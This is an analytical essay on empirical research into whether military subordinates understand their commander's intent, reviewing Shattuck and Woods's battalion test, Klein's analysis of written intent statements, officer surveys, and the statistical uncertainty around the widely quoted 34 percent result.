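# How well subordinates understand a commander's intent: the empirical studies

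## What an intent statement is for, and what it means to understand one

Commander's intent is what a commander wants an operation to achieve and why. Commanders state it for their subordinates in a short passage of their orders, called the intent statement. It matters most when the plan fails, because an officer whose instructions no longer fit the situation can still act on their purpose. From the 1990s, researchers in several countries tested whether subordinates understood such statements, and many found large gaps. In the best-known test, reported by Shattuck and Woods (2000) in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, company commanders matched their superior's intent in only 34 percent of cases. How bad that result is depends on what "understood" means, and researchers used the word in different senses.

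Three levels of command recur in the studies. A company has roughly 100 to 200 soldiers, usually under a captain. A battalion consists of several companies under a lieutenant colonel, and a brigade consists of several battalions under a colonel or brigadier. Each commander receives an order from the level above, makes a plan with a staff and issues an order to the level below, so a commander in the middle of the chain is both a subordinate and a superior.

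In the US and Canadian armies, a full written order, called an operation order, has five parts: situation, mission, execution, supply and support, and command and signals. The mission is a sentence stating what the unit must do and why. The intent statement comes in the execution part, next to the description of how the commander plans to use the force. *Commander's Intent Redux* (Rolls, 2025) gives a sample order that shows how the purpose at one level serves the purpose at the next. A battle group, which is a battalion with attachments, must seize two crossing points so that another battle group can pass through and attack. The brigade above them wants that attack to open the way for a division. An officer who knows this can see that holding one crossing firmly may be more useful than partly securing both, and the sample order does send a force to exploit whichever crossing goes better.

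Plans don't always cover what happens. The Marine Corps article *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* points out that once fighting starts, a commander may lose contact with subordinates until the next lull. Shattuck and Woods treat armies as one example of a system in which a distant supervisor works through people on the spot, along with nuclear power plants and air traffic control. They cite a field study of technicians using a computerised expert system, in which the correct route to a solution departed from the prescribed one in 78 percent of cases. Research on nuclear plants found that some operators kept following the rules by rote when events called for something else, and some departed from the rules without knowing enough to do it well. An intent statement should guard against both errors, since it lets subordinates depart from the plan and gives them a goal to work toward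 when they do.

Commanders must judge how much freedom to give their subordinates. Detailed instructions keep units coordinated but leave them poorly prepared to respond when something unforeseen happens. General instructions let each unit adapt, but the units may then coordinate only by luck.

In *Command Intent*, a collection edited by Stouffer and Farley (2008), the Canadian colonel Bernd Horn describes a case that went well. In August 1994 the Canadian commander of the UN mission in Rwanda had reports of mass killings in the south-east and few troops to send. He sent a platoon of fewer than 40 soldiers with a simple directive to provide a presence, so that people would feel safer, and to find out whether the reports were true. The soldiers devised a scheme of constant patrols, on foot and by vehicle, that hid how few they were. Local authorities took them for one or two companies, and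 villagers began to come home. Horn credits the platoon's understanding of the intent. The case was chosen because it ended well, so it cannot show how often this happens.

### From German practice to US doctrine

The US Army took the idea from Germany twice. Patterson's *Commander's Intent* (1995) starts with the Prussian victories of 1864 to 1871, which led American officers to study German methods. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff, taught that subordinates must understand the purpose of an order so that they can achieve it even when conditions force them to depart from its instructions. This is the core of *Auftragstaktik*, usually called "mission command" in English, in which the superior sets the aim and leaves much of the method to the subordinate. Eben Swift, an instructor at Fort Leavenworth, brought the practice of conveying intentions into American teaching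 in the 1890s. The Field Service Regulations of 1905, the Army's first formal doctrine, titled the second paragraph of an order "Intentions of the Commanding Officer".

Many officers nevertheless date commander's intent from 1982, when a new edition of the Army's main manual, FM 100-5, appeared. The term appears only briefly in that edition, in a section on mission orders. A January 1982 draft had contained a full definition by Lieutenant Colonel Huba Wass de Czege, who drew on the German doctrine of his day and had not read Swift. A nearly identical definition was published in 1986, and the 1993 edition replaced it with a new one. Patterson concludes that the Army had rediscovered the concept, which seems right on this evidence.

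Under the 1993 definition, the statement gives the purpose of the operation and the desired end state, which is the situation the commander wants when the operation is over. Officers two levels below the issuing commander must understand it, so a brigade commander's intent has to be clear to company commanders, who serve under the battalion commanders. The manual also warns that long accounts of how the commander sees the fight tend to inhibit initiative. The Army's 2019 manual on mission command, ADP 6-0, similarly defines intent as a clear and concise expression of the purpose and the desired military end state that helps subordinates achieve the commander's results without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned.

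Patterson complains that by 1993 intent had become "a thing, not a concept". Officers wrote it down at the start, and the manuals no longer expected commanders to update it face to face as the battle changed. Rolls, a Canadian infantry officer, goes further and would abolish the separate intent paragraph, because he thinks a mission with a clear purpose does the job in fewer words. The "Intention" heading in Canadian manuals of 1939 and 1949 was the forerunner of today's mission sentence. Canadian doctrine still had no intent paragraph in 1991, but the 2007 doctrine required one. Rolls dates the explicit intent statement in allied armies to the 1990s, although a US definition was in print by 1986. He is right that the idea is much older than the paragraph. A researcher who asks whether subordinates understood the intent may therefore mean the paragraph, the whole order, or something the commander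 never wrote down.

### Four steps, and where each can fail

Lawrence Shattuck, an army officer and behavioural scientist at West Point, divides the process into four steps. The senior commander formulates and communicates the intent, and the subordinate then interprets and implements it.

Formulation fails when the statement prescribes a method and leaves out the purpose, because a unit that cannot follow the method then has nothing else to guide it. Horn describes a failure of communication from his own experience. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, his battalion received an order to stand by, with little indication of what for. He gave his company commanders detailed orders covering the situation as far as he knew it, the probable tasks and places, and the importance of keeping everyone informed. Months later he came across the version that one platoon commander had passed on. It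 had shrunk to three lines: no idea what is happening, be prepared to move, could be anywhere on security-type tasks. Horn's intent had passed through a company commander, who had to interpret and reformulate it, so we cannot tell from the three lines alone where the information was lost.

Interpretation fails when the subordinate takes a term such as "delay" to mean something other than what the commander meant, or understands the intent but misreads the reports and so misjudges the situation. Shattuck noticed that this step is inherently difficult because the commander writes the statement expecting the battle to unfold in a certain way, but subordinates need the statement only when it doesn't.

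An officer may know what the commander wants and still fail at the last step, which is carrying it out. Shattuck and Woods saw one officer choose a response that he could not have completed in the time available. Others waited for more information before acting, or kept to their assigned mission while a nearby event put the larger aim at risk. An observer can find it hard to tell whether an officer misinterpreted the intent or failed to implement it. An officer who stays put may not have understood the purpose of the operation, or may have understood it and been afraid to move.

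### What the commander leaves unsaid

Suppose a colonel orders a company to capture a hill and expects, without saying so, that the captain will not shell the village at its foot, will not lose half the company on the way up, and will have enough soldiers and ammunition left to hold the hill against a counter-attack. Pigeau and McCann (2006), in *Establishing Common Intent*, call the spoken part explicit intent and the rest implicit intent. A commander leaves implicit intent unexpressed to save time and assumes that subordinates understand it. Their own example is an order to secure an area for humanitarian relief. A commander could elaborate on such an order almost indefinitely, but at some point has to stop and let people act.

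The Canadian defence scientists Pigeau and McCann define common intent as explicit intent plus the relevant implicit intent, to the extent that commander and subordinates share them. People share explicit intent mainly through dialogue, and implicit intent mainly through socialisation, by training, working and living in the same organisation. Pigeau and McCann came to think that sharing intent was not enough. Subordinates must also reason about as well as one another, because knowing the limits of acceptable action does not by itself enable them to find a solution quickly. And they must want the mission to succeed. Workers who work to rule, for example, understand what their employer wants but do only what the letter of their instructions requires. Complete common intent would require a unit of the commander's clones, so in practice commanders make up the shortfall by explaining more.

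Peder Beausang asked 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior commanders to draw a graph of the effort they put into making their intent clear over a twelve-month operation. Most drew a high level for the first four to six months and then a marked decline. Pigeau and McCann suppose that the commanders were growing confident that subordinates understood them correctly. That is plausible, but the graphs are based on the commanders' recollections, and nobody checked whether the confidence was justified.

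In earlier work, Pigeau and McCann pictured intent as a pyramid or iceberg. The explicit part is the small visible tip, and the layers of personal, military and cultural expectation below it get steadily broader. David Bryant, Ann-Renée Blais and Joseph Baranski, in their chapter of Stouffer and Farley's collection, like the idea but object that no evidence supports this ordering of the layers. They also warn that if common intent is defined as whatever makes command work well, the claim that good command depends on common intent is circular. To avoid this, researchers need a measure of common intent that does not infer it from success.

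### Three meanings of "understood"

Such a measure depends on what counts as understanding an intent statement. Understanding can mean at least three things: being able to restate the intent, being able to tell which actions fall within it, or tending to choose what the commander would choose in the subordinate's place.

These can differ. Suppose the colonel's intent statement adds that the company is to take the hill to keep the bridge below it open, so that a supply convoy can cross at dawn. The company finds the hill empty, but an enemy column is moving along the river towards the bridge. When a researcher asks about this situation in advance, the colonel says he would keep the company on the hill and stop the column from there with artillery.

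Captain Adams can repeat the intent statement without a mistake. But she digs in on the hill and lets the column go by, because she was assigned the hill. She would pass a test of recall but fail any test of whether she could act on the statement.

Captain Baker leaves one platoon on the hill and takes the rest of the company down to block the river road. If this would also keep the bridge open, with losses the colonel would accept, Baker has acted within the intent. A researcher who counts only answers that match the colonel's own would still mark him wrong.

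Captain Cole stays on the hill and calls for artillery, just as the colonel would, but only because he has misread the report and believes the column is coming for him. His decision matches the colonel's even though he did not consider the bridge.

Whether Baker has failed depends on what his army takes an order to be. Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command*, uses a distinction that David Alberts and Richard Hayes drew in 1995 between orders that bound a problem and orders that solve it. The first kind sets limits and leaves the subordinate free to look for the best answer within them. The second gives fuller guidance on how to reach the objective, and the subordinate should arrive at the answer the commander had in mind. Alberts and Hayes found the first kind in British headquarters, where directives were often about a third as detailed, and attributed the second to the US Army since the Second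 World War. In terms of the pyramid, an army that bounds problems accepts any solution inside the pyramid that includes the explicit tip, while an army that solves problems accepts only the slice the commander had pictured.

The evidence for a national difference is thin. Stewart cites a survey in which A. D. Firth asked 30 British and 30 American army officers whether the task, its purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them as commanders. Over 80 percent of the British officers chose the intent, and none chose the task. Of the Americans, 40 percent chose the intent, and the rest split about evenly between task and purpose. These results fit a national difference, but the samples are small and the two groups may have understood the word "intent" differently. Stewart calls any interpretation speculative.

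His observation about the researchers is better supported. He reviewed eight studies for Stouffer and Farley and found that the investigators described their aims in similar terms, but some treated an intent statement as a boundary and others as guidance towards a particular solution. Shattuck and Woods use both ideas in one text. They write that subordinates must rely on the intent statement "to bound the space of acceptable solutions", but they also want it to help subordinates respond as the commander would if he could see the situation through their eyes. Baker would meet the first standard but not the second.

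## What real intent statements contain: Klein's analysis and later surveys

Before Shattuck tested whether officers could act on an intent statement, the American psychologist Gary Klein had looked at what commanders put into one. In the early 1990s, Klein and his colleagues studied statements that US Army officers had written during brigade and battalion exercises at the National Training Center, a large manoeuvre ground at Fort Irwin, California. He presented the results in June 1993. Nobody had to act on the statements, so the study did not measure how well subordinates understood them.

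Later writers disagree about how many statements there were. Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, cites Shattuck's 1995 dissertation for a figure of 97 statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words, most of them between 76 and 200. Stewart and Rolls both give the number as 35, but Rolls reports the same shortest and longest lengths that Shattuck gives for the 97. None of them explains how the two numbers relate. Klein may have measured the length of all 97 statements and coded the content of only 35, in which case Rolls has combined figures from two samples. Rolls's report that 19 percent of the statements included the purpose of the mission supports this explanation, because 18 of 97 is 19 percent, whereas six of 35 is 17 percent and seven is 20. Stewart counts 8 of 35, or 23 percent, so on either figure more than three in four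 statements lacked the purpose.

### Seven types of information

Klein's group went through the 35 statements with military experts and drew up what he called a generic script for an intent statement, with seven slots to fill. He then returned to the same statements, cut each into blocks of a sentence or a paragraph that dealt with one distinct idea, and assigned every block to a slot. For each slot he counted the statements that had something in it. The colonel who sends a company to take a hill above a bridge could fill the seven slots like this:

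- Purpose, or higher-level goal: "The convoy has to cross the bridge at dawn, because the battalion on the far bank is almost out of ammunition."
- Objective, or image of the desired outcome: "At first light we hold the hill and the enemy cannot fire on the bridge."
- Sequence of steps: "One platoon climbs the north slope at midnight. The others follow when it reaches the top, and then you all dig in facing the river."
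- Rationale for the plan: "We are going at night because the slope has no cover."
- Key decisions: "If the enemy still holds the top at four o'clock, you will have to choose between pressing the attack and blocking the river road."
- Anti-goals: "I don't want us to win the hill and lose the bridge."
- Constraints and other considerations: "No artillery on the village."

More of the 35 statements contained an objective than any other type of information. The sequence of steps was the next most common, followed by the rationale, the constraints, the key decisions and the purpose, which appeared in 8 statements. Anti-goals were the least common, appearing in 5 statements according to Stewart's chapter for Stouffer and Farley. More than a third of the content described the plan, which appears elsewhere in the order anyway.

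This kind of count records only whether a statement included any information of a given type. A commander who wrote that the purpose was to defeat the enemy would score the same as one who explained about the convoy.

The shortage of purpose is still surprising, because the US Army expected commanders to understand the plan two levels up. Klein suspected that the exercises were the cause. They included no division or corps activity, so a brigade commander had no real higher operation to refer to. Stewart speculates instead that American commanders may tend to solve problems for their subordinates. The subordinates would then have little latitude and little need for the wider context, and their orders would contain more of the plan instead.

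Klein's counts also fit a third explanation, that the purpose was in the order but outside the paragraph he coded. The mission sentence includes a reason, and in May 1988 the Army's training and doctrine command had told commanders to copy the mission and concept of the next higher unit into the first part of the order. An officer who read the whole order might therefore have found the purpose that was missing from the intent statement.

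The same 1988 instructions help to explain why the statements contained so much of the plan. Major Ryan quotes them in the 1997 monograph *Initiative and Intent*: commanders were to expand on why the force had its mission, what results they expected and, in broad terms, how they pictured achieving those results. The Army's staff college taught a similar formula of purpose, method, end state and risk, and according to Ryan most commanders in the field kept using it after the 1993 manual dropped the method. The officers at the National Training Center who described their plans at length were probably doing what the Army had taught them. Holder repeats Shattuck's judgement that the statements often departed from doctrine. But Shattuck quotes the definition in the June 1993 manual, which was published in the same month as Klein's results, after the officers had written their statements.

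### One commander's written and spoken answers

Shattuck reproduces an intent statement of more than 200 words by a brigade commander at the National Training Center who took pride in writing clear statements that followed doctrine. The commander begins with the purpose, which is to protect the rear of the corps and the build-up of friendly forces arriving behind the brigade. To do this, the brigade must attack westward, destroy the leading enemy battalion and seize ground it can defend.

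In the next four sentences, well over half of the text, the commander assigns tasks. A light infantry unit will slip through to secure a hill and block the corridor beside it. A task force, as the brigade's main effort, will pin down the enemy's advance guard and destroy it with an enveloping attack. Artillery, aircraft and mines will wear the advance guard down and force it into a southern approach, where the task force can fire on it directly. The task force will then continue to the defensible ground. The commander closes with the end state, in which the enemy battalion is destroyed and the brigade holds two passes and is ready to defend against the regiments that follow.

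Shattuck objects that so much detail limits the subordinate commanders, because a unit that fails at its listed task has also failed to achieve the intent. If the advance guard turned north instead of south, the four sentences of method would be useless, though the first and last sentences would still apply. Yet the statement would do well in Klein's count of slots, because it has the higher purpose that most of his 35 statements lacked, along with an objective, a sequence of steps and some rationale. The count does not capture the statement's fault, which is that too much of it describes method.

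At a briefing later in the same exercise, a battalion commander asked the brigade commander to clarify his unit's mission. Somewhat frustrated, the brigade commander told him to "take care of this", because otherwise a task force could not get through. Shattuck thinks this was arguably a much clearer statement of intent than the one the commander had laboured over.

He has a point, because the battalion commander now had one job and the reason for it, which was what another unit needed. If he couldn't do the job as planned, he would know what result he had to achieve another way. The brigade commander also stated the reason as an outcome to avoid, the kind of content Klein found least often.

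But the spoken answer was for one officer, who presumably knew the order already and could see what "this" referred to, whereas the written statement was for the whole brigade. The spoken answer contains no end state, and other battalions could have done little with it. No one checked whether the officer who heard it went on to make better decisions.

Complaints about written intent statements have continued outside the US Army. A contributor to the British website Wavell Room (2021) argued, after several staff exercises, that modern intent paragraphs were confusing, especially for junior commanders and staff. The article relies on a tongue-in-cheek example, so it is better evidence of an officer's irritation than of how British commanders usually write.

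### What officers said a statement should include

Klein had inferred what mattered from what commanders wrote, but Peter Murphy, an Australian defence researcher, asked officers directly. He used Klein's list in an Australian Army experiment in 2000, which also tested whether subordinates ranked possible responses as their commander did. In the experiment, 76 army officers, from captain to colonel, rated the importance of each type of information on a six-point scale from "very low" to "critical". Murphy's version of the list had eight features because his military advisers wanted to split the mission's objectives from the image of the desired outcome.

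In Britain, Molloy and colleagues surveyed 103 serving personnel, 98 of them from the army. Respondents were not given a list to choose from, so each wrote down what information commander's intent should include and then said how important it was. Stewart matched the British categories to Klein's as closely as he could and compared the results of the three studies. The table shows the rank of each type of information, with 1 the highest.

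| Type of information | Klein: 35 US statements, ranked by how often included | Murphy: 76 Australian officers, ranked by rating | Molloy and colleagues: 103 British personnel, ranked by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 1 (counted together with desired outcome) | 1 | 2 |
| Desired outcome or end state | 1 (counted together with objective) | 2 | 1 |
| Purpose | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Sequence of steps | 3 | 4 | 3 |
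| Key decisions | 6 | 5 | no such category |
| Constraints | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Rationale for the plan | 4 | 7 | no such category |
| Anti-goals | 8 | 8 | no such category |

The British column has gaps partly because many respondents were unsure what the question covered. Some answered for the intent paragraph and others for the whole order, so the answers included items such as the main effort, which Stewart left out of his comparison. He also thinks some of what the respondents called the plan of action would have counted as key decisions in Klein's scheme.

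All three studies put the objective and the end state at the top. They differ on purpose, which Australian and British officers rated highly but American commanders seldom wrote down. Stewart sees a possible national difference, in line with the distinction Alberts and Hayes drew between American and British orders, but he cautions that what people say they value does not always predict what they do. The Australian and British figures are opinions, while the American figures come from practice, though only in exercises. American officers might have rated purpose just as highly if asked, and British officers might leave it out when writing orders while tired. To settle the matter, a researcher would have to code British and Australian statements as Klein coded American ones, and put the survey questions to Americans.

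Holder notes that Murphy found officers' views differed by level of command as well as by nationality. For instance, officers at different levels disagreed about whether a commander had to convey intent face to face or could leave it to written orders.

The Australians rated anti-goals lowest of the eight features, and the British survey produced no category that corresponds to them. These results are weaker evidence against anti-goals than they seem. A ranking does not show how far apart the ratings were, and most officers may find a feature useful even if it ranks last. The British survey was open, so the missing category means that few respondents thought of anti-goals, and those who had never seen one in an order had no reason to mention it.

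### What an officer needs when the plan fails

Ryan, an armour officer, thought the debate should have started with what an officer must know to use initiative well, rather than with what the intent statement should supply. He distinguished three situations that require initiative and illustrated each with a task force that has to break through an enemy obstacle. One part of the force gives supporting fire, another opens the gap and a third attacks through it.

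In a crisis, only part of the plan has failed. For example, the enemy delays the team that was to open the gap, so the supporting team, which has some equipment for the job, starts opening it instead. The attacking team then takes over the supporting fire. To make these changes, the officers must know one another's roles in the plan and how those roles fit together.

In a catastrophe, the plan no longer applies. For example, a large enemy force might appear on the flank while the task force is still on its way. Even if the radios work, the subordinates have to act before their commander can assess the situation, and what they do in the first few minutes shapes the next 8 to 12 hours. An opportunity can also make the plan irrelevant. The leading team might find a way round the defences and see a chance to reach a bridge a few kilometres further on. Its commander will go for the bridge only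 if he knows that the brigade needs forces across the river. In both cases, the officer needs to know the purpose of the larger operation and which results are essential to it.

Ryan concludes that the roles belong in the commander's description of the plan, and that the purpose and essential results belong in the intent statement. On this view, the four sentences of method in the brigade commander's statement were useful but in the wrong paragraph. A subordinate would want them in a crisis but would find them a hindrance in a catastrophe.

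He considered purpose the most important of the three. A 1997 Army staff manual had just made a broader statement of purpose optional, because some of its writers thought it repeated the reason given in the mission sentence. Others on the team replied that an order has two levels of purpose, one for the assigned task and one for the whole operation. Ryan agreed and called the change a serious mistake. A unit that knows only the reason for its own task has nothing to guide it when that task becomes pointless.

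The new manual also included "key tasks" in the intent, and Ryan worried that officers would list ordinary tactical tasks there. He contrasts two versions of the same intent. In the first, the force must breach the enemy's defences, destroy the reserve and pass the main effort through. In the second, it must create an open flank through which the main effort can attack, and prevent a counter-attack from the west. The second version still makes sense if the force finds it can drive round the defences.

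This is a good argument for stating purpose, and it explains why Klein's 8 out of 35 should worry an army that relies on initiative. But it is only an argument, because Ryan invented the situations and his assumptions determine how they turn out. To confirm his three kinds of information, he reviewed 92 years of doctrine and historical orders and found that commanders had regularly provided them, which, like Klein's counts, shows what commanders wrote.

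He also leaves out anti-goals, although his own bridge example suggests a use for them. A team commander who knows only that the brigade needs to cross the river might race for the bridge and leave the rest of the task force exposed. A sentence telling him what his superior wants to avoid could prevent this.

The surveys don't establish whether Ryan's list or Klein's is better. The officers' ratings may largely reflect what doctrine had taught them an intent statement should contain. Many were also used to writing orders, and at least 85 of the 103 British respondents ranked above captain, so few were junior officers on the receiving end. The officers also rated the headings without facing the kind of unforeseen event that makes an intent statement necessary. An officer may rate the end state highest but, when an enemy column is on the river road, get more help from a sentence about the bridge.

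A researcher could test whether anti-goals help by giving two groups of officers the same order, adding an anti-goal to one version, and then presenting both groups with an event the plan did not cover. If the anti-goal is useful, the group that had it should choose responses that fit the commander's intent more often. Winner and colleagues (2007) made a similar comparison, though not with anti-goals, and Holder reports that statements setting out the commander's priorities worked better than statements prescribing particular courses of action.

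## Shattuck's test with four US Army battalions

Unlike the surveys, Shattuck and Woods's test presented officers with an event that the plan did not account for. They studied four active US Army battalions: two armoured, one mechanised infantry, and one cavalry squadron (the equivalent of a battalion). In each, they compared what the battalion commander expected four company commanders to do with what those four said they would do. Their chapter on the test was published in 2000. Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, published the same year in the army journal *Military Review*, describes the test's setup in more detail. The fieldwork was probably several years old by then, because Shattuck had finished a dissertation on the communication of intent in 1995.

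### Two weeks of planning and two surprises

Each battalion commander received a brigade order, with maps, to defend a sector and be prepared to counter-attack. The researchers based this order on a real scenario from the National Training Center. The commander and his staff had a week to write a battalion order, including an intent statement. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander.

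These were good conditions for understanding a commander's intent. Nobody was under fire, and the briefings gave each battalion commander a chance to notice if a company commander had misunderstood him. The battalion commander and his operations officer also knew that the research was about intent, so he had good reason to write a careful statement. The company commanders had heard only that the battalion was practising how to write orders, so they probably gave the intent statement no more attention than usual.

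An investigator read each battalion's orders and wrote two situation reports describing anomalies. In one, something stopped the companies from carrying out their specific mission, although they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objectives. In the other, they completed the mission with relative ease and had to decide what to do next. For the company that the colonel sent up the hill, a landslide closing the north slope would be the first kind of anomaly, and finding nobody at the top would be the second.

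These situations can lead officers into different mistakes. A blocked officer may keep trying to get past the obstacle, while a successful one may wait for instructions. Shattuck and Woods give only the combined results, so we can't tell which situation caused more trouble. The investigator also wrote the reports to fit each battalion's orders, so the four battalions faced different problems, and some may have had easier ones.

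The battalion commander saw the reports first and said how he expected each company commander to respond. The company commanders then received the same reports and reasoned aloud on video about what to do. The battalion commander watched the tapes and decided whether each response matched his expectation. Former battalion commanders also watched the tapes as neutral observers and commented on how each battalion handled intent.

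The battalion commander had to commit to his own solution before watching the tapes, so he could not easily approve any sensible answer and decide afterwards that it was what he had meant. But with his own solution in mind, he may have marked down a good alternative because it was not his.

### From 17 matches to 11

Four company commanders in each of the four battalions responded to two anomalies, for a total of 32 episodes. The battalion commanders accepted the response in 17 episodes, or 53 percent. The researchers then examined those 17 more closely and removed six.

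Three of the six were coincidences in which the company commanders stayed where they were, as their superior wanted, only because they had misread their information. Captain Cole was lucky in the same way when he held the hill because he thought the column was coming for him. In the other three, the company commander proposed something substantially different from what the battalion commander had expected, but the battalion commander accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines".

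The two deductions need different justifications. A measure of whether the officers understood the intent should exclude the coincidences, because a lucky choice shows no understanding, but should count the officers who were thinking along the right lines. A measure of whether they did what their superior expected should count the coincidences and exclude those officers. Each measure gives 14. The researchers get 11 only by requiring both the expected action and a sound reason for it in the same episode, which is a strict standard.

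They describe rechecking the accepted responses to find false matches, but they don't describe rechecking the 15 rejected responses, even though a battalion commander could have rejected an action that would have served him well. The 34 percent figure is therefore better read as a low estimate than as a central one.

| What counts as a match | Matches out of 32 | Share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
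| The battalion commander accepted the response | 17 | 53% | 36 to 69% |
| The same, without the three coincidences | 14 | 44% | 28 to 61% |
| The same, without the coincidences and the three substantially different responses | 11 | 34% | 20 to 52% |

Shattuck and Woods give no margins of error. The intervals in the table come from the Wilson method, which the US standards agency NIST describes in its statistics handbook. For a share *p* of *n* episodes, the limits are

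(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With 11 matches in 32 episodes, *p* is 0.344 and the limits are 0.20 and 0.52. So if the episodes were independent draws from all such episodes in the army, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from a fifth to slightly over a half.

But the 32 episodes were not independent, because each company commander answered twice, and an officer who reads orders carefully will probably do well both times. If each officer's two results always matched, the 32 episodes would provide no more information than 16, and the interval around 34 percent would widen to 16 to 59 percent.

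The eight episodes in each battalion also shared one order, one intent statement and one judge, so a vague statement or a severe judge would lower all eight results together. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of episodes in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With *m* = 8 and *ρ* = 0.2, the factor is 2.4. The 32 episodes are then worth about 13 independent ones, and the interval runs from 15 to 61 percent. We cannot calculate the real correlation from the totals, so 0.2 is only an illustration. Shattuck and Woods do not explain how they chose the four battalions, and the interval does not account for the possibility that the battalions were unusual.

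Mismatches were common by this standard, even allowing for the uncertainty. If the true rate of matches were 61 percent, about two in every five company commanders would still do something their battalion commander did not expect, or do the expected thing for a bad reason. Later writers often quote the figure of 34 percent, but it is much less certain than their use of it suggests.

### What the officers said as they decided

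The recordings are more informative than the score. Shattuck and Woods sorted the officers' remarks into six kinds: requests for more information, statements about the situation, references to procedures, references to the intent, proposed courses of action, and plans to coordinate with others.

Company commanders who matched their superior's intent began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They cited procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order, and they recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting. Commanders who did not match the intent generally did not mention the intent statement.

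The officers may have done better because they consulted the statement, or able officers may simply do everything on this list, in which case the statement may have added little to what they would have decided without it. The study can't separate these explanations because no group of officers worked from an order that lacked a statement. The battalion commander also listened to each officer's reasoning before ruling on the response, and he may have been more lenient with subordinates who quoted his own words. Judges who saw only the final decision would have avoided this bias.

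Some of the failures had little to do with intent. One officer planned to move his company to a new position, but the move could not have been completed in time, and the enemy would have struck the company's flank on the way. Other officers had the reports about enemy units but did not take them into account when assessing the battle.

In a real battle, the officers who waited for more information would have received further reports, so a short wait might have been reasonable. In the test, however, the battalion commander judged the decision to wait as their response. The officers who kept to their assigned mission after a major event on a neighbouring part of the battlefield were more clearly wrong, because they had an intent statement, which is meant to prevent that error.

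The disagreements over terms such as "delay", which Shattuck found in some cases, may be harder to notice. Suppose a commander thinks that delaying the enemy means giving up ground slowly, and his subordinate thinks it means holding a line until a set hour. The subordinate can then follow the order as he understands it and ruin the plan. The briefing might not expose the problem, because both men would use the same word. Shattuck and Woods suggest that commanders check understanding by putting hypothetical situations to their subordinates in advance. The disagreement about "delay" would become clear as soon as the subordinate had to say where his company would be at noon.

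For these reasons, the 34 percent figure measures the officers' whole performance, and understanding the intent was only one part of it. Stewart, writing for Stouffer and Farley, reaches the same conclusion from the recordings.

The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck saw no sign that those with longer service did better. This is surprising if Pigeau and McCann are right that people come to share implicit intent by training and working together. But 16 officers are too few to rule the effect out. Suppose the longer-serving half had matched in 8 of their 16 episodes and the newer half in 4 of theirs. If length of service made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Months in the job are also a crude measure of contact, since some commanders may talk with their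 subordinates much more often than others.

### Paths and spaces

Shattuck and Woods partly blame the way commanders write their intent statements. They borrow a distinction from Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight's 1991 textbook on artificial intelligence, in which the solution to a problem can be either a path, which is a sequence of steps, or a state, which is a condition to reach by any steps that work. Under the army's 1993 manual, intent statements were supposed to describe a state, but those in this study still included a method, which was often very specific and in effect prescribed a path.

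An obstacle does little harm to the colonel's plan for taking the hill if he has foreseen it, as he foresaw that the enemy might still hold the top at four o'clock. He did not foresee an empty hill with an enemy column on the road below, so his plan has no steps for getting from that situation to an open bridge at dawn.

The company commander now needs to know the limits that any solution must stay within. The convoy has to be able to cross, and no shells may fall on the village. Shattuck and Woods call the area inside such limits a solution space. They want the intent statement to define it so that the officer can act freely within it as the local situation requires.

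They support this with British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's rule that "only variety can destroy variety". If an opponent has ten moves and a player has only one, the game can end in ten ways. With two moves, the player can cut the number of outcomes by up to half. Shattuck applies the rule to battle, arguing that an enemy with ten possible courses of action has a clear advantage over an officer whose orders leave him only one.

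This is a persuasive account of what intent statements should do, but it leaves a gap in explaining the test results. The researchers say that the battalion commanders' intent statements contained enough information to help with both anomalies, but also that very specific intent statements offer no help when something unforeseen happens. These claims can both be true if each statement included a usable purpose and end state alongside a method that had become useless, and the company commanders relied on the method. The test cannot show whether the battalion commanders were at fault for burying the purpose or the company commanders for overlooking it, because the researchers did not give some officers a statement that described a path and others a statement that marked out a space.

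### Acting as the commander would

Stewart thinks the scoring made the officers look worse than they were. As he reads the study, the battalion commanders judged whether a response matched the one they had proposed rather than whether it fell within the limits of their intent, so an alternative that would also have satisfied the commander counted as a failure. He predicts that judges could accept either response if researchers repeated the test in an army that treats intent as a boundary. Some of the 15 rejected responses may therefore have been acceptable.

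This matters most in the blocked mission. The companies could no longer do what the order told them to do, so every useful response had to depart from explicit instructions. Stewart retells a story about a Prussian major who made a tactical error by following a superior's direction. The major said in his defense that he had learned to treat such an order as the king's own. Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major in the belief that he would know when not to obey. An army that thought this way would hesitate to fail an officer for giving an unexpected answer.

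The objection could change the result a great deal. Suppose an episode counts as a success when the officer understood the intent and acted within it, whether or not he did what his superior expected. The coincidences still don't count, but the three officers who were thinking along the right lines now do, so the score is at least 14 of 32, or 44 percent. If five of the 15 rejected responses were also within the intent, the score would be 59 percent, and if all 15 were, it would be 91 percent. That last figure is almost certainly too high, since the rejected responses included a move that would have exposed a company to attack and decisions that put the battalion's larger aim at risk.

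The chapter also contains some evidence against Stewart. Shattuck and Woods's diagram of the procedure shows the battalion commander comparing each response with both his own response and his intent. The battalion commanders accepted three responses that differed substantially from what they had expected, so they were not simply looking for their own answer. If they were that lenient throughout, the 15 responses they rejected failed a fairly generous test. How to interpret their judgments depends heavily on the exact question the researchers asked them, which neither published account quotes.

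The same three episodes weaken Stewart's wider conclusion. He takes the study as support, though not conclusive evidence, for the view that the US Army uses intent to lead subordinates to a particular solution. In these episodes, however, serving American commanders accepted a different solution because the thinking behind it was sound. The researchers proposed counting the episodes as mismatches, so the strict standard reflects the study's design much more than how American officers treat their subordinates' ideas.

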